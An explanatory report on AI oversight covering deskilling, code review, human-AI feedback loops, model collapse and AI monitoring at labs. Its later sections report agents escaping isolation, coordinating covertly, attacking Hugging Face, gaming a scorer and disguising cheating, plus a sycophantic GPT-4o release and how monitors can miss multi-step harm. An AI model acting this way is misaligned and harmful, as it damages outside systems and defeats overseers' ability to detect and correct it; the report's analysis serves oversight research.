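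The people who handed over the coding finished only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked about concepts, and they learned far less. But the six groups averaged about four people each, and people chose how to use the assistant, so more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and scored higher. The table suggests that some ways of using AI preserve learning, but the randomised comparison supports only the overall gap.

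The experiment covered one library and one short session, so it can't show whether the gap would persist after a month of work. The assistant was also much weaker than current agents. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior.

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a skill people already have comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021, switching it on for some days and off for others. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. Doctors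 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

All nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so a fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the "before" and "after" periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to mean fewer adenomas, and included more men, which tends to mean more. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, points out that the patients could still have differed in other ways. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct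 evidence of deskilling and treats this result as an early signal.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

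| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% doesn't show that they improved, because the three with the lowest starting rates did few of the later examinations. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the group performed about as well after using AI as before, with no clear loss or lasting gain in skill. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, although the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%.

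The two studies may be compatible. The Norwegian trial ignored the smallest polyps, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same in the Polish study, so any loss may have been mostly in growths that are easier to miss and less urgent. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, and may never have come to depend on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, even links training with AI to better performance later. The medical evidence makes deskilling a real possibility but does not establish it. It also concerns doctors who still did the examination themselves while AI pointed things out, whereas an engineer who delegates to an agent may stop doing the task altogether.

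### How closely people read AI-assisted code

People can pay less attention to AI work even while they still have the skill to check it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines whether this is part of a wider change. It compares code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with review from October 2025 to June 2026.

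People reviewed close to 80% of ordinary changes, about the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of contributors, so a few busy projects probably account for it. For 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the reviewed share fell from about half to 20%, though it fell much less in projects that were active throughout.

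Reviewers wrote far fewer comments for each line of code, however. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. This looks like a collapse in attention, but the rate can fall simply because changes get longer. If a reviewer writes two comments on a 400-line change and two on an 800-line change, her comments per line halve even if she read every line of both. The totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish make it possible to separate the two causes:

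| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and fell equally for both kinds of change. Most of the decline came from longer changes.

Longer changes can be a problem because a reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each change has half as much time per line when the change is twice as long. But the study also counted program-generated files, which nobody would normally read, and these may account for some of the extra lines. The "no AI detected" group also includes an unknown amount of AI-written code, because many AI tools leave no trace.

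The number of comments doesn't directly measure how many mistakes people catch. Reviewers may write fewer comments because the code is cleaner or because an AI reviewer has already raised the obvious problems. They may also approve code with one click, which still counts as a review. The data are therefore good evidence that human comments haven't kept up with the volume of code, but weaker evidence that people are missing more mistakes. The projects were public, so review inside the leading companies could be better or worse.

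### Making checks effective

People don't always become passive as they get used to AI. In a 2026 study of how people use its agents, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding tool were more likely than new ones to let the agent act without asking permission each time, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving every step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop"), which may be a better use of their attention. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they give their agents harder jobs. Watching also works only if people can see a mistake while the agent is working and can still undo it.

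Feeling accountable seems to help as well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less automation bias. This is one reason they propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for AI research must show that they understand it. But a person can be formally accountable without feeling accountable. A company could make a reviewer answerable for 300 changes a day, and she would still have less than two minutes for each.

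She also needs a workload and pace that let her think. Bainbridge argued that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed she can follow, even if that is less efficient. For an AI company, this might mean that agents submit small changes, each with a single purpose, and wait for her decision on each one. That would slow development, which is a serious problem for a company with rivals. A badly designed check can also make results worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

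To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or train on a simulator. Engineers might similarly write and debug some of the AI's training code themselves every week. Practice can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience from ordinary work.

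Bainbridge recommended catching rare faults with alarms rather than human vigilance, and building machines that fail obviously. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. An agent could hide a fault in a training run the same way. If part of the data goes missing and the agent fills the gap with average values, every chart looks normal, so the engineer sees no sign of a problem. Requiring the agent to stop and report missing data would help more than telling the engineer to be vigilant.

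A company can also measure its reviewers by planting faults among the changes they see. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers have less reason to lose trust in the AI if they know about the test and learn right after each review which faults were planted. Ten planted faults would usually be enough to distinguish the alert reviewer from the inattentive one in the earlier example. Someone who catches 80% of faults will find at least five of the ten about 99% of the time, while someone who catches 20% will do so about 3% of the time. If the planted faults are all of familiar kinds, though, a reviewer who finds them could still miss a kind of mistake that only an AI would make.

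## Does working with AI change people's judgement?

A reviewer can stay alert and skilled while her idea of good work changes. Suppose an engineer prefers short, plain code. Her company's model writes long code that guards against every conceivable error, and after a year of reading it she starts to find plain code careless. She approves more of the long code, the developers train the next model on her approvals, and that model writes even longer code. Testing her attention by planting faults in the code wouldn't reveal the change, because she still catches them all.

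This is the second loop, human-AI co-evolution. Researchers have studied it longest in recommender systems, the programs that decide which videos, products or routes to show people.

### Recommender systems

Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing that shows how such a loop can escalate. A program uses past reports to predict where crime will be highest, police go there each day, and the crimes they discover become new reports. If two districts have the same amount of crime but chance has given one eleven reports and the other ten, the police go to the first and find crime there. Nobody patrols the second, so it produces no new reports, and the gap in the records widens every day. In the simulation, the resulting pattern of crime looked nothing like the historical one. The researchers who built it could correct the problem by sending fewer patrols to a district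 as crimes discovered by patrols there were added to the data.

Recommendations can change people's tastes as well as the records. On a music service, people who saw recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more alike. A mathematical study found that a perfectly accurate recommender would quickly narrow its users' interests, but that a larger catalogue and some randomness in users' choices would slow this down. Greater accuracy can make this narrowing worse, because people who are always shown what they already like have little chance to discover anything else. A study of YouTube found that its recommendations could increase political polarisation, mainly through users' existing preferences.

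Few of these studies follow the whole loop. To do that, researchers would need to know, over many rounds, what the system showed people, how they responded and how the company retrained the system on their responses. The platforms own most of this data and rarely release it.

### A small bias, exaggerated and returned

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to an AI and back to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in all. The main one worked like this:

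1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second at a time, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.
3. Fifty other people, who began with no overall bias, judged 300 groups. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "more sad" 56% of the time on average, and 61% by the last block of trials.

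The people in the third step had learned to judge the faces as sadder. They weren't just copying the network, because the 56% and 61% include only the answers they gave before seeing the network's.

When people took the network's place, the bias didn't grow. A second group studied the first group's answers and then said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and hardly changed. People changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. Believing that the answers came from an AI explains part of its greater influence. When the researchers passed human answers off as an AI's, people's bias did increase, reaching about 55% by the last block.

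The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a three-point bias added, its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random answers with the same three-point bias, it labelled every picture "more sad". If 53% of the answers are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts which, always choosing "more sad" matches more answers than any other strategy. Systems may therefore exaggerate human bias most where people's judgements are least consistent. In AI development, that is more likely to affect judgements about which research ideas are promising than about whether code runs.

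The researchers tested only one round of the loop. They didn't train a second network on the last group's answers, and they don't know how long the effect lasts. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from reviewing research. And participants saw the AI's answer each time but not the correct one, so they had little feedback to correct their own judgements.

### When a bias grows

A simple model shows what would happen over many rounds. Let *b* be the size of people's bias in one round, in percentage points. Three things then happen:

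- The system learns the bias and exaggerates it by a factor *k*, so the system's bias is *kb*.
- People move a fraction *a* of the way from their own view towards the system's, which adds *a*(*k* − 1)*b*.
- Outside evidence, such as a failed experiment or a colleague's objection, removes a fraction *r* of the original bias.

In the next round, people's bias is

*b* × (1 − *r* + *a*(*k* − 1))

so it grows unless *r* is at least *a*(*k* − 1). Suppose the system exaggerates by a fifth (*k* = 1.2), people move a quarter of the way towards it (*a* = 0.25), and the bias starts at 3 points:

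| Share of the bias that outside evidence removes each round (*r*) | Bias after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 points |
| 2% | 5.4 points |
| 5% | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |

A fairly small correction is enough to stop the growth. But without any, the bias grows from 3 points to only 3.15 in the first round, which nobody would notice. To limit the bias, developers can reduce *k* by checking whether a system exaggerates its training data, and reviewers may reduce *a* by writing down their own verdict before reading the AI's.

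The model treats everyone as alike and keeps all three numbers constant, which can't be right for long. With the values from the face experiment, where *k* was about 5 and *a* about 0.4, the bias would pass its maximum of 50 points in three rounds. People may also stop following a system once its bias becomes obvious. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If that is typical, people could follow a bias further when it grows slowly than when it appears suddenly.

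Evidence from forecasting suggests that people are not absorbing AI's errors, which would have made their mistakes more like AI's since chatbots became popular. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared human and AI errors across categories of question, and found a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. The kinds of question may have changed in the meantime, so this doesn't show that chatbots made forecasters more independent. The high earlier correlation suggests that the models had learned their errors from people. Forecasters also have unusually strong outside evidence, because they eventually find out whether they were right, while someone choosing between research programmes may never find out.

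### Can a whole population get stuck?

A false belief can also spread because people mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots could produce *lock-in*, in which some beliefs become dominant and persist while alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking rough measurements and tells the AI what she currently believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the result already includes her own belief, so she counts that belief twice and becomes too confident. She then tells the AI her more confident belief, and the cycle repeats.

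Whether this does lasting harm depends on how much they trust one another. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, and *N* − 1 the number of people. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If one person has evidence with a weight of 1, it reaches the AI with weight λ₁ and comes back to each person with weight λ₁λ₂. Across the whole group, it comes back with a total weight of

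(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, so new measurements eventually dominate and everybody converges on the truth. Above 1, the echoes grow. At 1.1, the fiftieth echo has more than a hundred times the weight of the original evidence, so new measurements barely count and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if λ₁ and λ₂ are both slightly above 0.1.

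"Wrong" here only means "not exactly right". If a hundred people's early errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the group may get stuck very near the truth. Lock-in is more dangerous when many people start with the same mistake, since later evidence can't correct it. The model assumes that nobody realises the AI is repeating what people told it.

A system that keeps track of where claims came from might avoid double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to respond to new evidence and ignore repeats. After a single observation had been retold eight times, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than with ordinary training. But the researchers told the models which reports shared a source, and in real conversations people often don't know this.

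Qiu and colleagues also simulated lock-in with 100 copies of a language model, each playing a person who consults an authority on a controversial topic. Opinions converged on an extreme for all four topics. However, the researchers set how much each copy trusted the authority and gave the copies no new evidence from outside, so we can't infer much about real people from the result.

The study's evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and OpenAI's models on a public website. The study measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in messages from about 167,000 users over a year. If new models reinforce what users already think, variety should start falling faster whenever a new version replaces an old one. On the study's main measure, this happened at all three switches it could examine. Among the most active users, all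 six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The overall trends were less consistent, with variety on these topics falling among people using GPT-4 but rising among those using GPT-3.5. What people ask a chatbot about also isn't the same as what they believe, and an update might change which tasks they bring to it. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised experiments. Their study clearly explains how lock-in could happen, but gives only weak evidence that it is happening.

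### When users approve of the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

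Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday because of how the model was behaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

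People at several points in this loop made conflicting judgements. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, not whether it led them to quit their job on impulse the following week. OpenAI now says it will let testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

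Users may not correct this themselves, because they can prefer a system that is bad for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and others, who found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. The answers also made people trust, prefer and depend on the AI more. Training on users' preferences would therefore make the next version more sycophantic.

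### What should a system aim for if it can change what people want?

Better measures of satisfaction wouldn't fully solve this problem, since a system can also satisfy people by changing what satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he sees −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Showing him none scores zero, so a system that maximises his total rating over three or more steps will make him a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start.

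The obvious remedy is to respect Bob's original wishes. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system met him, this would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a flaw in each:

| What the system tries to do | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment | It gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfy the person as she is at the end | It can ignore every objection she had along the way |
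| Satisfy the person as she was at the start | It can hold her to wishes she has outgrown |
| Satisfy the wishes she would have developed without AI | It gives up on helping her develop better ones |
| Satisfy her at each moment, but leave her wishes to develop as they would without AI | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfy her right now and ignore the future | It still has reason to offer clickbait |
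| Satisfy the one version of her whose wishes are correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Act only if every version of her would prefer the result to having no AI | Often the only acceptable action is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second aim, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. A chatbot can then earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

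The last aim is the most promising for reviewers of AI research, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which influences are legitimate. If an assistant teaches an engineer to spot a new kind of fault, she would probably welcome this both before and after learning it. If the assistant makes her less strict, she may be comfortable with the change afterwards, but she would have objected beforehand. This test is too cautious for everyday use, since people sometimes need to hear things they would rather not. But a difference between how someone would judge a change before and after it happens could still serve as a warning sign.

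### Learning or manipulation?

People have always let tools and advisers change how they think. Writing, maps and statistics have mostly changed it for the better, and Engelbart wanted computers to do the same. A good engineer who worked with a capable model for a year would change her mind about some things.

Human judgement need not stay as it was, because working with an accurate AI can improve it. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was moving to the right. After people worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. After they worked with one that consistently gave too high a figure, their own estimates became too high as well.

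But AI differs from earlier tools in how many people it can reach and how quickly developers can change it. A librarian may also recommend books and learn from readers' reactions, as Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge, but she advises one town, while a single AI system can advise millions of people. If a thousand librarians have different blind spots, some readers will still find the books that other librarians missed. A popular AI system can give all its users the same blind spot, and its developers can retrain it on users' reactions faster than a profession changes its habits.

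It is hard to say in general what separates learning from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same pattern of changing wishes can look sinister or desirable depending on the circumstances. If the pattern came from a child who hated piano lessons at first and later loved them, it would look like good teaching.

It helps to ask whether an AI's influence on someone's judgement would still work if the person understood it. Teaching can still work when the teacher explains how she is changing a pupil's mind, whereas flattery tends to fail once someone recognises it. It also helps to ask whether the person can check what they have learned against something the AI doesn't control, as a pupil can by working through a proof herself.

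An AI system can mislead people even when everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied people trying to work out a hidden rule from examples. Suppose the rule is "any even numbers" and someone guesses "numbers that go up by two". A sycophantic assistant offers 10, 12, 14, which fits both, so she becomes more confident in the wrong rule. A random example such as 8, 2, 30 would have shown her the mistake. Ordinary GPT models behaved much like one the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses.

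People also can't reliably tell how much AI has influenced them. In the dots experiment, participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are learning would have to test them without AI on cases where it knows the right answer. Where no right answer exists, as with the engineer's taste in code, it can at least compare her verdicts with those of people who haven't worked with the model.

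### Models that learn from themselves

Models also depend on human-written text, because they can get worse when they learn only from other models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on real text, had it generate an artificial version of that text, trained the next model on that version, and repeated the process. Each model inherited the errors of the one before and added its own. The paper calls this *model collapse*.

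Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual disease, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the disease and can't pass it on. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

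Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the danger comes from discarding old data. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Performance fell steadily when each model's output replaced the previous data, but not when they added it to all the earlier data, including the original stories. In a simplified mathematical version, the error added each round shrinks with the square of the round number, so the total is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64. If the data grow but are entirely synthetic, the error keeps rising, though slowly. The protection was also weaker for images. Models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

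*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks towards zero. Part of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and finds that the mixed-data model is worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. A model could always be slightly worse without ever becoming useless. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of the term, adds that the error can stay bounded even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero.

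Developers can also collect new human data in every round. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives the minimum weight these data need in training to prevent collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that prevention requires more human data than earlier work implied. Formal checking can also protect against collapse. AlphaProof could learn from its own proofs because a formal system checked them. People's contribution matters most where no such checker exists.

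People may also help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups repeatedly revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

But fresh human data protect a model only if they contain something that didn't come from the model. Approvals from the engineer who has come to prefer long, defensive code count as human data, yet they partly feed the model's own habits back to it. A developer who wants an independent check would need some judgements from people who haven't seen the model's work, and would have to keep collecting them as such people become harder to find.

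## How much of what AI agents do does anyone see?

People never read most of what agents do inside an AI company, because there is too much of it. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 370 a second. Reviewing each decision for ten seconds would take about 17,000 people working full time.

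The company relies instead on *oversight by exception*, in which programs screen everything and people look only at the cases those programs pick out. These programs, called *monitors*, are often AI models themselves, and they can block an agent's action or report it. Anthropic published figures on its monitors in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint reported them in some detail.

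An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. A separate offline system later reads transcripts, the records of what agents did. It flags some for more automated review, which sends the most serious cases to people.

| Stage | How many | Who or what looks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in August | More than 1 billion | Online monitor |
| Decisions blocked in August | About 21,000 (one in 47,000) | Online monitor |
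| Transcripts flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week | More automated review |
| Cases escalated | About 50 a week | People |

People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The offline system flags one or two cases in every thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If each case is a transcript, then agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see one in every one to two million of them.

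Fifty cases a week, or ten each working day, is few enough for a small team to spend hours reading each one. If 200 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts were serious, choosing the fifty at random would turn up a serious one only about every ten weeks. Ranking the transcripts makes better use of people's time, but it also determines which ones they never see. Even a perfect ranking would leave 150 of the 200 serious ones unread.

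People also see these cases late, after the agent has acted. Someone who reads an escalated transcript can repair the damage or tighten the rules, but only the online monitor, which is a program, can prevent an action.

### What a low block rate can hide

One block in 47,000 sounds reassuring, and Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave. But the block rate shows how often the monitor objected, which isn't the same as how often it should have. Three very different situations, all invented, would each produce 21,000 blocks in a billion decisions:

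| Harmful decisions | Harmful ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Harmful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20,950 | 50 |
| 22,000 | 20,900 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 180,000 |

A company that knew only its block rate couldn't tell which row it was in. It could rule out the top row by examining some of the blocked decisions, because almost all blocks in that row are false alarms. But at least 95% of blocks are correct in both of the other rows, so somebody would have to look at what the monitor let through to tell them apart.

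According to Infobae, Anthropic proposes measuring oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate. These are roughly how much the monitors screen, how quickly they do it and how often they pass something on. All three are worth publishing, but coverage and latency don't show whether a monitor judges well, since one that instantly approved everything would have full coverage and very low latency.

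One way to estimate how many harmful transcripts the monitors miss is to read a random sample of those they didn't flag, though this reveals common faults better than rare ones. If people read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand is harmful. With 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be nearly 50,000 harmful ones.

To test a monitor on rare faults, developers can stage harmful behaviour and count how often the monitor catches it. Anthropic tests its offline monitor and describes the tests, along with the monitoring's limitations, in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026). Like faults planted for human reviewers, such tests cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought of. An agent that a researcher asked to misbehave may also hide its behaviour less carefully than one that misbehaves for its own reasons.

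Some harm comes from several decisions combined. One agent might loosen a test, another might rely on the result, and a third might delete the old log during routine cleanup. Each step looks harmless to a monitor that sees only that step. Anthropic says its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A miss rate measured on single actions wouldn't show how well the monitoring catches such behaviour.

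### What an AI reviewer adds

Anthropic's engineers share code review with an automated Claude reviewer. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users.

A third is better than it sounds, because every one of those bugs had already got past the engineer who wrote it and whatever checks were in place at the time. The figure therefore measures what the AI adds to the work of engineers and existing checks, rather than how many bugs it finds overall. However, it leaves out false alarms, and engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

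People may also check less carefully once they know a machine is checking too, which is automation bias again. If engineers catch 90 of every 100 bugs and the AI catches a third of the remaining ten, about seven get through. If the engineers relax and catch only 85, fifteen reach the AI and ten get through, as many as before the company had an AI reviewer. The real result would probably be somewhat better, because the AI should be good at finding the easy bugs that the engineers had started to miss.

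The larger uncertainty is how well the result applies to code that Claude wrote, since the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. Anthropic is less confident about faults that every copy of a model might share, including any copy used as a monitor. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates catastrophic harm from misalignment as "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and pervasive.

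Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. AI reviewers can do much of the searching for ordinary bugs. People's time is then probably best spent reviewing changes to the monitors and AI reviewers, since a fault in those can hide faults everywhere else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how quickly people notice when agents do something seriously wrong. The best documented is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),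 OpenAI says that an internal research model was the main driver of the attack and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 8 July | Agents begin using an unsanctioned message board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack winds down |
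| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This was nine days after the attack began and twelve days after the agents started talking to one another.

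OpenAI could have noticed the behaviour much earlier. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that the company found it had emerged more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them. More escalations would help people notice warning signs, but not if they see a sign and carry on.

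The agents moved much faster than the people responsible for them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Someone who reviewed their work weekly would have found out only after it was over.

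OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, though it made this judgement after the event, when it already knew what to look for. If so, the company had a suitable monitor but wasn't using it where it was most needed. It makes sense to lift some restrictions when testing how well a model attacks, because a model that refuses can't show its ability, but that isn't a reason to stop monitoring it. Somebody would also have had to respond to an alarm, and OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

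### Investigating agents with agents

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Reading the messages alone, at thirty seconds each, would take one person almost fifteen working weeks.

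So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They were specialists investigating a problem they already knew about, and they still saw most of it through other agents. A company that screens millions of transcripts for problems it doesn't yet know about has a harder job.

In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. The agents also worried about a check on their methods that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put in place.

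These explanations suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers better would help prevent theft, while removing impossible tasks would address one reason agents cheated. The investigation couldn't explain why OpenAI had missed the earlier warnings, because its scope excluded the incidents during training and the company's own inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which METR says could take weeks or months.

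### Reading a model's reasoning

The investigators learned about the agents' motives from their *chains of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. Their actions alone couldn't have distinguished them from agents that had misunderstood their instructions. A monitor that reads reasoning may also catch a plan before the agent carries it out, while one that sees only actions can't detect it until the first suspicious step.

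In August OpenAI included more monitoring of this kind in its response to the attack. In September it reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. That weakens one of the main safeguards OpenAI was relying on, just as its models were becoming more capable of causing harm.

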